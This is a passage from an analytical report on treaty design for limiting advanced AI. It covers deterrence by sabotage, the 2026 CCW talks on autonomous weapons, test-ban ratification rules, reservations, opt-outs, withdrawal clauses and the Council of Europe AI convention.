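*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that such a threat requires governments to draw clear red lines around activities they can monitor, and to be able and willing to carry out the sabotage. Security at AI projects must also fall within a narrow range, strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for a rival state to see the work and disrupt it.

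As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue, if companies made their projects highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, states could deter one another only by threatening missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Companies have commercial reasons to improve their security anyway, so less overt forms of sabotage may not stay available for long.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a researcher at RAND, argues that even now the threat "just isn't credible", because neither the United States nor China has the means to carry it out short of nuclear weapons. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* observes that destroying data centres in peacetime would also be a dramatic escalation, since most historical sabotage took place during wars.

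Others doubt that governments could tell when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival's progress would be harder to observe than the proposal admits. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they can count missiles, and that methods for testing them are imprecise. They add that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make governments quick to attack in a crisis. Under a sabotage policy, a government might therefore miss the decisive project or attack a harmless one.

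In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer critics by arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an unbeatable advantage. They say the urge to sabotage would exist with or without their proposal, so governments should adopt measures to make the situation more stable. This is a reasonable case for agreeing on red lines in advance, but it does not show that the threat of sabotage would work, since a government can want to stop a project and still lack the means.

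*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, much as nuclear powers protected their missiles during the Cold War. A rival would then gain less by striking first, and American development could continue. The same resilience would make sabotage less effective as a way to enforce a limit on AI, because a protected state could also withstand a Protective Action.

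## How one state can block a treaty: consensus and entry into force

A single government can block a treaty at two points. If delegates work by consensus, it can object when they decide whether to start drafting or when they adopt the text. If the treaty needs that government's ratification to enter into force, it can decline to ratify. The need for consensus obstructed the talks on autonomous weapons in November 2026, and the treaty banning nuclear tests has been waiting for required ratifications since 1996.

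### The elements agreed in September 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has 128 parties, which have added protocols on weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. They have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. In 2023 they told a group of government experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2025). The experts could propose what a set of rules might contain, but could not decide whether the rules would be binding. The experts also had to adopt their report by consensus, so any government could block any part of it.

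The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, combined governments' proposals into a draft that delegates revised for two and a half years. They adopted the final version on 4 September 2026. He summarised it the following week at a preparatory meeting, recorded in a machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The text describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, confirms that the laws of war apply to it, and requires human control and judgment over its use. It also lists ways to reduce risks and hold people accountable.

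Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on late changes, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The final text no longer refers to ethics, to the design and development of weapons, or to whether a weapon is predictable, reliable and traceable. A commander who cannot predict what a weapon will attack has little control over it, so the cuts weakened the main requirement. But according to In den Bosch, users must still be able to understand a weapon's likely effects, so part of the requirement remains.

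### What governments wanted next

The experts left the next step to the CCW's Review Conference in November. At the preparatory meeting, Austria, Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked for negotiations. Brazil said that merely continuing the experts' discussions would be unacceptable. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that seven states, these five plus Belgium and Ireland, formally proposed negotiations before the conference.

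Russia told the same meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. It wanted the experts to remain "a forum for discussions". The United States asked for a multi-year mandate, more meetings each year, and subgroups on legal and technical questions, but did not say whether new rules should be binding. India also wanted more time. China supported developing rules within the convention, but only under a mandate that every party could accept.

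The United Nations General Assembly, which decides by vote, called for negotiations in October by 163 votes to five, with nine abstentions, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained. Only Russia, Belarus and North Korea had opposed a 2024 resolution on the subject, which passed with 166 votes, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN: Start Talks on Treaty to Ban ‘Killer Robots’* (2025). The 2024 resolution, which led to a meeting in New York, was less demanding of governments, so the United States and Israel may have voted against the later one as much because of its stronger text as because they had changed their minds.

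### Five days and a night in Geneva

A consensus rule usually covers procedure as well as substance. In 2025 the regional groups struggled to find a chair for the annual meeting of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The Ugandan ambassador eventually accepted on condition that delegates skip the general debate, and they finished in 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. In Australia's *Working paper* (2025), fifty states had also protested against attempts to keep observers out.

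When the Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026, the first dispute was again over observers. Russia objected to letting the European Union and civil society groups take part in the debate. The conference could not adopt an agenda without Russia's consent, so delegates spent most of the week in closed informal meetings. They never carried out the planned review of the existing rules on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

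Governments disagreed about timing as well as legal form. The seven states wanted a treaty within a year, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, which summarises *The Guardian*. A clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026).

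*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the drafting. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and he had to rely on others for what delegates said behind closed doors. The table follows his description of the draft mandate.

| Time | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
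| Early in the week | Negotiate | A legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate", still in dispute | A "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments", still in dispute |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate | First a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
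| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus | An instrument that includes "prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | Elaborate, by consensus | An instrument |

Russia's chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised him to accept any negotiations. By 2:00 on Saturday the majority had already given up the promise of a treaty, but Russia still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Delegates removed both and announced the result at 4:30.

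The final mandate is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. The experts may recommend a legal status for it, including that of a binding protocol, Anews reported. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said the parties would decide at the end whether to make it binding, non-binding or a mixture, according to Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı*.

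### Who else was against a treaty

Russia's refusal is well documented, but press accounts contradict one another about other states. Stanciuc reports that two EU diplomats told Politico the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. The *Guardian* summary adds France and Germany to the opponents and lists China among the states that supported a protocol or were open to one.

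Public positions support only part of this. Germany's foreign ministry said it had been ready to negotiate a binding protocol but would also accept another mandate that won consensus, according to Head Topics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*. France had told the preparatory meeting in September that it could support negotiations but would be flexible. Both governments were therefore willing to settle for less than a treaty, which is different from opposing one. China's cautious statement in September and abstention in October are weak grounds for counting it as a supporter.

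The consensus rule helps to explain the confusion over who opposed negotiations, because once Russia had objected, other reluctant governments did not need to reveal their positions. One diplomat told AFP that only a single delegation was actively opposing negotiations, but Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, replied that "nobody's innocent" and suggested that others were sheltering behind Russia (Head Topics, *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*). If he is right, other governments would have objected had Russia consented, and there might still have been no treaty.

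### Progress or failure

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. Thöni pointed out that, after more than ten years of discussion, the parties had agreed to start work on an instrument. The new mandate goes further than the 2023 one because the experts must now draft the instrument itself, rather than just its elements. They have two years to do this, although the United States had wanted five.

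Critics said the result fell short of what most states had asked for. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Løvold argued that Russia and the United States had kept a veto over any future move towards binding rules in the CCW.

The critics have the better case on binding rules. Russia can still block the experts' report, the choice of legal status and the adoption of any protocol, and nothing in November made it less likely to. The 2028 deadline is a modest gain. The previous mandate asked the experts to finish "preferably before the end of 2025", and they took until September 2026.

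The majority has another procedure under Article 8 of the convention. A state can propose a new protocol in writing, and the UN Secretary-General must then ask all parties for their views. If a majority (65 states) agrees, he must convene a negotiating conference open to every country, as Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) explains. Human Rights Watch counted 70 parties in favour of negotiations by September, so the supporters may already have enough support to convene one.

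But Article 8 might only postpone the veto, because it requires states to adopt new protocols in the same way as the convention, which they adopted by consensus in 1980. In den Bosch had warned in March that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty, according to The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*. Governments have done this before, for landmines and cluster munitions.

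### The case for consensus

Several governments defended the consensus rule before the conference, including some not suspected of wanting to block a treaty. Singapore said a binding instrument would "hardly be considered effective" if the states most capable of building these weapons stayed out. South Korea and Japan also argued for keeping the major powers involved. South Africa wanted a mandate to negotiate but warned that moving the talks elsewhere would deepen divisions.

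The ten-state example above gives this argument some support. If the refusing state is a strong competitor, the others may find a treaty without it worse than no treaty, so they lose little when it vetoes one. An army that faces Russian drones may not want to give up similar weapons if Russia keeps its own. Governments are also more likely to carry out rules they helped write.

Consensus has produced strong rules in the CCW. In 1995 its parties banned laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, before any army had used them widely, and the United States, Russia and China all later joined the ban. The parties have not banned another type of weapon since, although they added duties to clear unexploded munitions in 2003. Blinding lasers were easy to give up because armies had other ways to disable an enemy. Autonomous weapons are already changing how armies fight, so the laser ban is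 weak evidence that consensus can produce rules on them.

The argument's weakness is that a state can attend talks without accepting limits. Russia attended throughout and promised nothing. Its presence also shaped the text, because the other states kept weakening their proposals to try to win its agreement. In 2025, Austria had warned that adopting a poor definition for the sake of consensus could damage the subject for decades, while the United States argued that states needed both quality and consensus, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*.

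Negotiators can also keep a powerful state in the talks without giving it a veto. The conference that wrote the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea sought consensus for years but allowed a vote if all efforts to reach it failed. Delegates made large concessions to the United States, but it voted against the final text, mainly because of its rules on deep seabed mining. The conference adopted the treaty by 130 votes to four. The United States has never joined, though it accepts most of the rules as customary law.

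### The test-ban treaty and its 44 states

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. Governments negotiated it in Geneva at the Conference on Disarmament, which also works by consensus. In August 1996 India blocked the finished text, objecting that it did not commit the nuclear powers to disarm by a set date. Australia then took the same text to the General Assembly, where India had no veto, and states adopted it in September by 158 votes to three.

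That vote got the treaty adopted, but any of 44 named states could still stop it from taking effect. Under Article XIV, the treaty enters into force 180 days after all 44 have ratified it. These are the members of the Conference on Disarmament that took part in its 1996 session and had nuclear power or research reactors. Britain, China and Russia insisted on a formula that included India, Pakistan and Israel, because they did not want to give up testing while those states remained free to test. India saw the clause as an attempt to force it to join, and refused to sign.

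By 2025, 178 states had ratified the treaty, but only 35 of the 44. The other nine fall into three groups:

- India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed.
- The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48.
- Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying that it wanted to match the American position.

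Several of these states can blame one another for not ratifying. Pakistan watches what India does, Egypt links ratification to Israel's nuclear arsenal, and many observers think China is waiting for the United States. If each state will ratify only after another does, they can all wait indefinitely without any one of them appearing solely responsible.

Even without such rivalries, a long list of required states is risky. Suppose each of the 44 had a 95% chance of ratifying and decided independently. The chance that all of them would do so is:

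0.95<sup>44</sup> ≈ 10%

If the treaty had needed any 40 of the 44 states to ratify, the chance of entry into force would be about 93%. Real governments do not decide independently, and with nine ratifications missing, the treaty would have failed the lower requirement too. But the list also gives a veto to states of little importance to nuclear testing. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, which ratified in 2004, was on the list because it had a research reactor.

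The treaty has had some effect even though it is not in force. Its signatories fund a network of more than 300 stations that monitor for nuclear explosions, and the network detected all six North Korean tests. No other country announced a nuclear test from 1999 to 2025. Governments may have had reasons other than the treaty not to test, since the established nuclear powers can study their weapons with computer models and data from old tests. The delay weakens verification, because inspectors cannot visit a suspected test site until the treaty is in force.

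### A condition that states could waive

The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America and the Caribbean, originally set conditions for entry into force that were nearly as demanding. Every state in the region had to ratify it, outside powers with territories there had to accept its terms, and the nuclear powers had to promise to respect the zone. Each party also needed a safeguards agreement with the IAEA.

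The drafters then let any state waive these conditions for itself and be bound at once, even if its neighbours were not. Mexico waived them when it ratified. By April 1969 eleven states had done the same, which was enough to set up the treaty's agency. Brazil and Chile ratified without waiving the conditions, so the treaty did not yet bind them, and Argentina did not ratify at all.

Brazil and Argentina were the two states in the region most able to build a bomb, and during the 1970s and 1980s both ran nuclear programmes that inspectors could not fully see. The treaty bound them only in 1994. By then civilian governments had replaced their military rulers, and the two countries had agreed in 1991 to inspect each other. The parties had also amended the treaty in 1992 so that the IAEA, instead of the regional agency, would carry out sensitive inspections. Cuba was the last state to join, in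 2002.

The waiver let willing states create a working treaty that was ready when Brazil and Argentina changed their minds. It probably did not persuade those two to join, because their reconciliation with each other explains the timing better. The waiver suited states like Mexico, which lost little security by renouncing the bomb before Brazil did, but Brazil and Argentina had good reason not to use it because they were rivals.

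The same difference would matter in an AI treaty. In an agreement to share incident reports, states could safely waive a requirement that every listed state ratify, since an absent state would mostly be a free rider. Few governments with frontier developers would waive Chinese or American ratification of a training ceiling. But if drafters left out the waiver entirely, any other state on the list could also keep the treaty from entering into force, as under the test-ban treaty.

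### A council of two

In MIRI's draft, the veto continues after the agreement enters into force, because the United States and China must both agree to any Executive Council decision that changes the existing position. This veto has one advantage over the one in the CCW, where a state that blocks a decision keeps autonomous weapons free of new rules. Under the draft, a deadlock leaves the existing ceiling in place, so neither power could raise it alone to let its own companies train larger models.

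The consensus rule works badly when one of the two powers is the suspected violator. As in the data-centre dispute above, either power could block even the mildest responses, such as an inspection on its own territory or a finding against itself. The rule would not prevent the most dangerous response, in which the accuser invokes Article XII to sabotage or bomb the suspect data centre. The accuser could then veto any penalty for doing so.

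The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues could bar an accused member from voting. The UN Charter has such a rule for the Security Council's attempts to settle disputes peacefully, though not for sanctions, and members have seldom applied it. On a council of two, the rule would mean that only the accuser could vote. A larger council would avoid this. The test-ban treaty would let inspectors visit a suspected site if 30 of the 51 members of its executive council approved, and no member would have a veto.

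The United States and China have both signed the test ban treaty, and both belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which neither can stop a challenge inspection by its vote alone. They therefore do not always insist on a veto. But neither has ratified the test ban, and they accepted the inspection rule for chemical weapons, which mattered much less to them than AI does.

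## Opt-outs, reservations and withdrawal

A government that would block a treaty or stay outside it may object to only one clause, or it may accept every clause now but worry about being unable to leave if a rival pulls ahead. Drafters can sometimes win over such a government by exempting it from the clause or giving it a right to withdraw, without weakening the terms for everyone else. Either concession has drawbacks for the other parties.

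| Device | What the reluctant state gains | What the other parties lose |
|---|---|---|
| Reservation | It joins on terms that it has partly written itself | They no longer share one set of rules |
| Opt-out in the text | It can skip an obligation that the drafters have singled out | The states most likely to break that obligation may escape it |
| Optional protocol | It joins the main treaty and ignores the extra duties | Inspections or courts may reach only states that few people suspect |
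| Temporary exemption | It has time to adapt, or to see how the treaty works | They have less protection in the early years |
| Withdrawal clause | It can leave if circumstances change | They cannot count on the limit lasting |

### Reservations and the object-and-purpose test

A state writes its own reservation when it joins a treaty. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, another party that does not object within 12 months is normally treated as having accepted it. Neither state can then hold the other to the excluded clause.

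A party that objects to a reservation can refuse to have any treaty relations with the reserving state, but it has to say so. Otherwise, the treaty still applies between the two states, except for the disputed clause to the extent that the reservation covers it, so an ordinary objection is mostly a protest.

Reservations can change what a treaty does. When Britain, France and the Soviet Union joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons, they reserved the right to use these weapons against non-parties and against any state that used them first. So many other states did the same that the ban became, in practice, a promise not to use the weapons first.

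The main legal restriction is that a reservation may not defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The International Court of Justice set out this test in a 1951 opinion on the Genocide Convention, and Article 19 of the Vienna Convention adopted it. A treaty can also forbid reservations or permit only certain ones.

The test is hard to apply because often nobody has the power to make a binding ruling. When the United States ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992, it reserved the right to execute people for crimes they committed before age 18. Eleven European governments objected. The committee that oversees the covenant found the reservation incompatible with its object and purpose, but the United States kept it. The executions stopped only in 2005, when the US Supreme Court ruled them unconstitutional.

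A reservation that excluded military data centres from an AI training ceiling would probably fail the test, because those data centres could train the models the ceiling exists to prevent, while one that gave a host an extra day before inspectors arrived would probably pass. Reciprocity would give the other parties little protection in either case. In a trade treaty, Brazil can withhold from Canada whatever Canada withholds from Brazil, but a country that trains a model above the ceiling can't limit the effect to the state that made the reservation.

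### No reservations, or a seven-year exemption

The Chemical Weapons Convention bars reservations to its articles, so every party has formally accepted challenge inspections. It allows reservations to the annexes, which contain the lists of chemicals and the inspection procedures, only if they are compatible with the convention's object and purpose.

The 1998 American law that lets the president refuse such an inspection has much the same effect as a reservation. The US Senate also required, as a condition of ratification, that no sample taken by inspectors leave the country for analysis. The United States never submitted either exception as a reservation, so the other parties had no formal procedure for objecting. A ban on reservations can lead states to write exceptions into national law, where other governments have less say over them.

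The 1998 statute of the International Criminal Court also forbids reservations, but Article 124 allows a temporary opt-out. A state that joins can refuse the court's jurisdiction for seven years over war crimes committed by its nationals or on its territory. It cannot exclude genocide or crimes against humanity. France, which had many soldiers on missions abroad, insisted on the clause. The United States wanted broader protection for its soldiers and voted against the statute.

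Only three of the International Criminal Court's more than 120 members have used Article 124 of its statute, which lets a new member temporarily exempt itself from the court's jurisdiction over war crimes. France gave up its exemption in 2008, about a year early, and Colombia's ran out in 2009. Ukraine claimed one when it joined in January 2025, but only for its own nationals, so the court can still try Russians for war crimes in Ukraine. In 2015 the members voted to delete the article, but the deletion needs ratification by seven-eighths of them and has not taken effect.

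The clause helped to bring in France and weakened the treaty only modestly, since France ended up with the same obligations as everyone else. A seven-year exemption from a limit on AI training would be far too long. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, the rate used earlier, it falls more than 2,000-fold in seven years. During that time, an exempt state could finish the work the agreement was meant to prevent.

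Permanent opt-outs suit states that will never accept a term. China used one when it excluded sea-boundary disputes under Article 298 of the Law of the Sea Convention. An optional protocol reverses the default by binding only states that separately join it. The UN Convention against Torture has about 175 parties, but only about half have accepted the 2002 protocol that lets international inspectors visit their prisons, and the United States, China and Russia are not among them.

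### The choices in the AI convention

The Council of Europe's AI convention permits one reservation, for federal states whose provinces control some of the subjects it covers. Most of the convention's flexibility is in Article 3, which defines its scope.

According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the national security exemption applies regardless of who does the work, so it can cover a company that builds software for a spy agency. The convention normally covers ordinary policing and the civilian use of systems that also have security uses. Parties must still respect international law in the activities they exempt.

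The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, each party must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen. According to the explanatory report, the other measures need no new law and can be voluntary. A party can amend its declaration at any time.

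Suppose a bank uses AI to decide who gets a loan, and the decisions significantly affect customers' human rights. A party that applies the full convention to companies must make sure a rejected customer can get enough information to contest the decision and can complain to an authority. A party that prefers other measures might instead publish a voluntary code for banks.

Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, reconstructs the negotiations from interviews. The United States would accept binding rules only for public bodies and companies working for them, and wanted each party to decide whether to extend the rules to its other companies. Congress had not agreed on AI legislation, so the Biden administration had no domestic law to base wider commitments on. Canada, Japan and Britain supported the American position.

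The European Commission wanted the convention to cover companies by default, as the EU's AI Act does, and to let parties opt out. A government could have ended up with the same obligations under an opt-in, but, as EURACTIV's *EU's AI ambitions at risk* (2023) pointed out, it would have avoided the embarrassment of publicly exempting its companies from a human rights treaty.

The dispute stalled the talks in January 2024. The United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain threatened not to sign if the treaty applied to private companies, according to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies*. The final text is closer to the American design, but the Commission secured a requirement that each party declare how it will deal with companies.

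US officials wanted the treaty to cover national security, partly because this would make it hard for a government that abused human rights, such as China's, to join. Trying to keep a rival out was unusual, since drafters usually worry about how to bring holdouts in. Hoxtell reports that EU governments, which had insisted on a national security exemption in the AI Act, gave the Commission no mandate to include the subject, and the United States eventually gave way.

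### Did the exemptions widen participation?

Critics say the exemptions leave out the subjects that most need rules. The Council of Europe's own parliamentary assembly, PACE, unanimously approved an opinion saying that treating the private sector differently "creates a significant loophole". Karine Caunes of CAIDP complained that the text did not fully cover the systems with the greatest impact, which private companies deploy. A coalition letter in ARTICLE 19's *EU AI convention must not contain rights carve outs* had urged negotiators to reject blanket exemptions for national security.

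The negotiators respond that a stricter treaty would have had fewer members. Thomas Schneider, who chaired the talks, argued that the rules had to be binding but leave governments room to adapt them to their own laws. Many EU governments, including those of Germany and France, also put broad participation ahead of an ambitious text. They could do so because the AI Act already bound them to stricter rules. When North Macedonia signed in May 2026, its justice minister said he particularly welcomed the flexibility, according to the Macedonian news site Meta.mk.

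All five governments that had threatened to stay out did sign. By late October 2026, 20 states and the European Union had signed, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Only the EU had ratified, on 15 May 2026, after the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, as the Ukrainian legal news site Sud.ua reported.

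The convention is therefore not in force. It needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and would take effect three to four months after the last of these. Since only the EU had ratified by late October, it cannot take effect before February 2027.

The EU and Norway have declared that they will apply the convention's obligations to companies, the EU through the AI Act. Ukraine has declared that it will take "other appropriate measures" instead.

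The exemptions got the states that demanded them to sign the treaty, but none of those states has yet ratified it and become bound by it. Hoxtell considers American ratification highly unlikely under President Trump. Only the EU, which had wanted the treaty to cover companies by default, has ratified it. If Britain, Canada or Japan ratifies, the negotiators' case for the exemptions will look stronger, but the treaty will still require little of the companies that build the most advanced models.

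### How common these clauses are

Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, has the best evidence on how often governments use such devices. She drew a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. Of these, 70% contain a withdrawal clause and 19% contain an *escape clause*, with some containing both. An escape clause lets a party suspend an obligation temporarily without leaving the agreement, for instance when a surge of imports threatens an industry. The escalator clauses in the naval treaties served a similar purpose.

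Many agreements also expire unless the parties renew them. Koremenos reports in *The Continent of International Law* that just over half of the environmental agreements and more than 80% of the economic ones have a fixed duration. Reservations are common in human rights, where states had attached them to 32% of the agreements, according to her opening chapter, *(Re)discovering the continent*.

She argues that governments choose these clauses to deal with particular problems. Fixed durations and escape clauses help when nobody knows how an agreement's costs and benefits will turn out. Reservations and vague wording help when governments want to cooperate but disagree about the terms. Notice periods for withdrawal also vary systematically, so drafters do not seem to just copy them from one treaty to the next.

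An AI agreement would face both uncertainty and disagreement, so on this evidence its drafters would probably want several forms of flexibility. But the data cover only the text of treaties, so they can't show whether a clause persuaded a holdout to join or later weakened the treaty. The sample also includes many routine agreements, such as bilateral investment treaties, which are a poor guide to a worldwide limit on a strategic technology.

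### Leaving under a "supreme interests" clause

Arms-control treaties usually let a party leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Under Article X of the NPT, a withdrawing party must give three months' notice to the other parties and the Security Council, and describe those events. The withdrawing party is the only judge of its own interests, so the clause gives no one else the power to stop it.

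The three-month notice period for leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered little protection when North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. North Korea argued that it had already served all but one day of the period after first announcing its withdrawal in 1993, and it declared itself free of the treaty the day after its 2003 announcement. The other parties have never formally agreed on whether that was valid.

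Governments leave treaties fairly often. Helfer (2005) counted more than 1,500 withdrawals from multilateral agreements since 1945. The United States has used supreme-interests clauses to leave two nuclear treaties with Moscow, the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019, each after six months' notice.

A long delay before withdrawal can outlast the government that wants to leave. The Paris climate agreement barred parties from giving notice for the first three years and then required them to wait another year. Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would withdraw, but it could not leave until 4 November 2020, the day after the election he lost. His successor rejoined, so the country was outside for only 107 days (Huikuri, 2023). When Trump ordered a second withdrawal in January 2025, the three-year bar had expired, and the United States was out of the agreement a year later.

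### Five departures from the landmine treaty

The 1997 Ottawa Treaty bans anti-personnel mines and allows no reservations. A party that wants to mine even one stretch of its border therefore has to withdraw from the treaty. It must explain its reasons and wait six months. If it is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over.

In 2025, five countries bordering Russia gave notice that they would withdraw from the Ottawa Convention. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025. Finland followed on 10 January 2026, according to UNN's *Finland officially withdrew from the Ottawa Convention* (2026), and Poland on 20 February, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). About 160 parties remain.

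Russia had never joined, and for years its neighbours accepted that. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?*, a study of Finland by the Swedish defence research agency (FOI), attributes the change mainly to new assessments of Russian strategy and tactics after the invasion of Ukraine. It also cites political shifts in the United States and Finland, and Finland's population and economy. In the ten-state example, this corresponds to a rise in L, the harm that a rival outside the agreement does to those inside, after they had joined. States that can tolerate a holdout when they join may not be able to do so ten years later.

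The remaining parties now have to work around the departures. Sweden is still bound by the mine ban and interprets it strictly, but its defence plans are closely tied to Finland's, so FOI expects difficulties when their forces operate together. Finland plans to acquire one million mines. *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines threatens to reverse decades* (Overton, 2026) criticises the plan as a danger to civilians.

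President Zelenskyy signed a law on Ukraine's withdrawal from the mine ban treaty in July 2025, according to *Finland finally withdraws from the convention banning anti-personnel mines* (Dzheripa, 2026), but the treaty does not let a country leave in the middle of a war. Ukraine says it has "suspended" the treaty until the fighting ends. Canada, the UN and legal experts reply that the treaty does not allow suspension, Global Rift reports.

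The wartime rule keeps the ban in place when armies are most tempted to use mines. It also gives a government that expects a war a reason to withdraw before it starts, which may have made Russia's other neighbours less willing to wait.

### How much notice an AI agreement would need

A notice period gives a withdrawing state time to reconsider and the other parties time to respond. A large existing cluster could exceed a training ceiling within days, so the notice period would be almost the only warning.

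A government could also use the notice period to prepare. In 2024 xAI said it had built a data centre with 100,000 chips in 122 days. Six months' notice, as in the landmine treaty, would leave time to build something similar and begin training on the day the limits ended, unless the agreement restricted construction during the notice period.

The right length depends mainly on what the remaining members would need to do. These are rough estimates:

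| Response | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Restart their own training on chips they have kept | Days to weeks |
| Cut off chip exports and coordinate with allies | Weeks to months |
| Build large data centres from scratch | About four months at the very fastest; often more than a year |
| Negotiate a replacement agreement | Probably years |

Three months might be enough for members that had kept their chips under seal to resume training. Members that had dismantled their chips would want a year or more. Governments that fear superintelligence no matter who builds it would not want to resume training, so they would need time for diplomacy or sanctions instead.

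*How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) argues that states are more likely to sign environmental treaties that require relatively long notice before withdrawal. One possible reason is that the delay also protects each member from a sudden departure by the others. The finding may not apply to AI, where a government that thinks its rival is months from a decisive lead has much more to lose by waiting.

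MIRI's draft agreement would require a state to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing. During that time, the state would have to give up its large chip clusters and otherwise help inspectors confirm that it could not build dangerous AI after leaving. This would protect the remaining members well, but the state would gain little by withdrawing. The United States or China might refuse to join an agreement that it could leave only by giving up its AI industry.

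A less demanding clause would keep inspectors in place and forbid the leaving state to build new clusters or move chips until the notice period ended, after which it could do as it liked. Six months' notice on those terms would probably protect the other parties better than a year's notice during which the leaving state could expel the inspectors and prepare in secret.

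## Sequenced and phased commitments

A right to withdraw lets a hesitant government join an agreement now and leave later. Negotiators can also start with part of an agreement and add the rest in stages, which lets such a government delay its commitment. They can order the stages in four ways.

| Design | Case | What brings the next step | What a refusal stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy subjects first | Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | A new negotiation | The next subject; earlier ones stay in force |
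| A few states first | Gradual enlargement of an organisation | An outsider's application and the members' approval | That outsider's entry |
| Obligations that grow by date | The Montreal Protocol's grace period | The calendar | Nothing, unless the state breaks or leaves the treaty |
| Obligations triggered by another state's action | American and Soviet nuclear reductions, 1991 | A matching move by the rival | Further moves by either side |

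### Easy subjects first: the test ban of 1963

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests in 1958. Aircraft and ground stations could detect a test in the atmosphere from far away, but the seismometers of the time could not reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. By early 1963 it was asking for seven visits a year on Soviet territory. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three at most and suspected that the inspectors would be spies.

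In the summer of 1963, the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union left underground nuclear tests out of the ban they were negotiating. In less than two weeks of talks in Moscow, they agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which each side could monitor with its own instruments. The Partial Test Ban Treaty entered into force that October, and none of the three has tested in those environments since.

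France and China refused to join. France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. The other three could tolerate this because France had only a small arsenal in 1963 and China had not yet tested a bomb.

### Did the first step delay the second?

The main danger of starting with an easy subject is that a partial agreement may reduce the pressure for a full one. Much of the public anger about nuclear testing in the 1950s concerned fallout, especially radioactive strontium in children's milk. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty still allowed underground tests, which released far less fallout, and the protest movements shrank after it was signed.

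In the treaty's preamble, the three governments promised to keep negotiating until all tests ended, but instead they moved their tests underground. The United States averaged about 24 tests a year from 1951 to 1958 and about 45 from 1964 to 1970. President Kennedy had contributed to this increase by promising his military chiefs a vigorous underground programme, which helped win their support. About two-thirds of all American and Soviet tests took place after the treaty.

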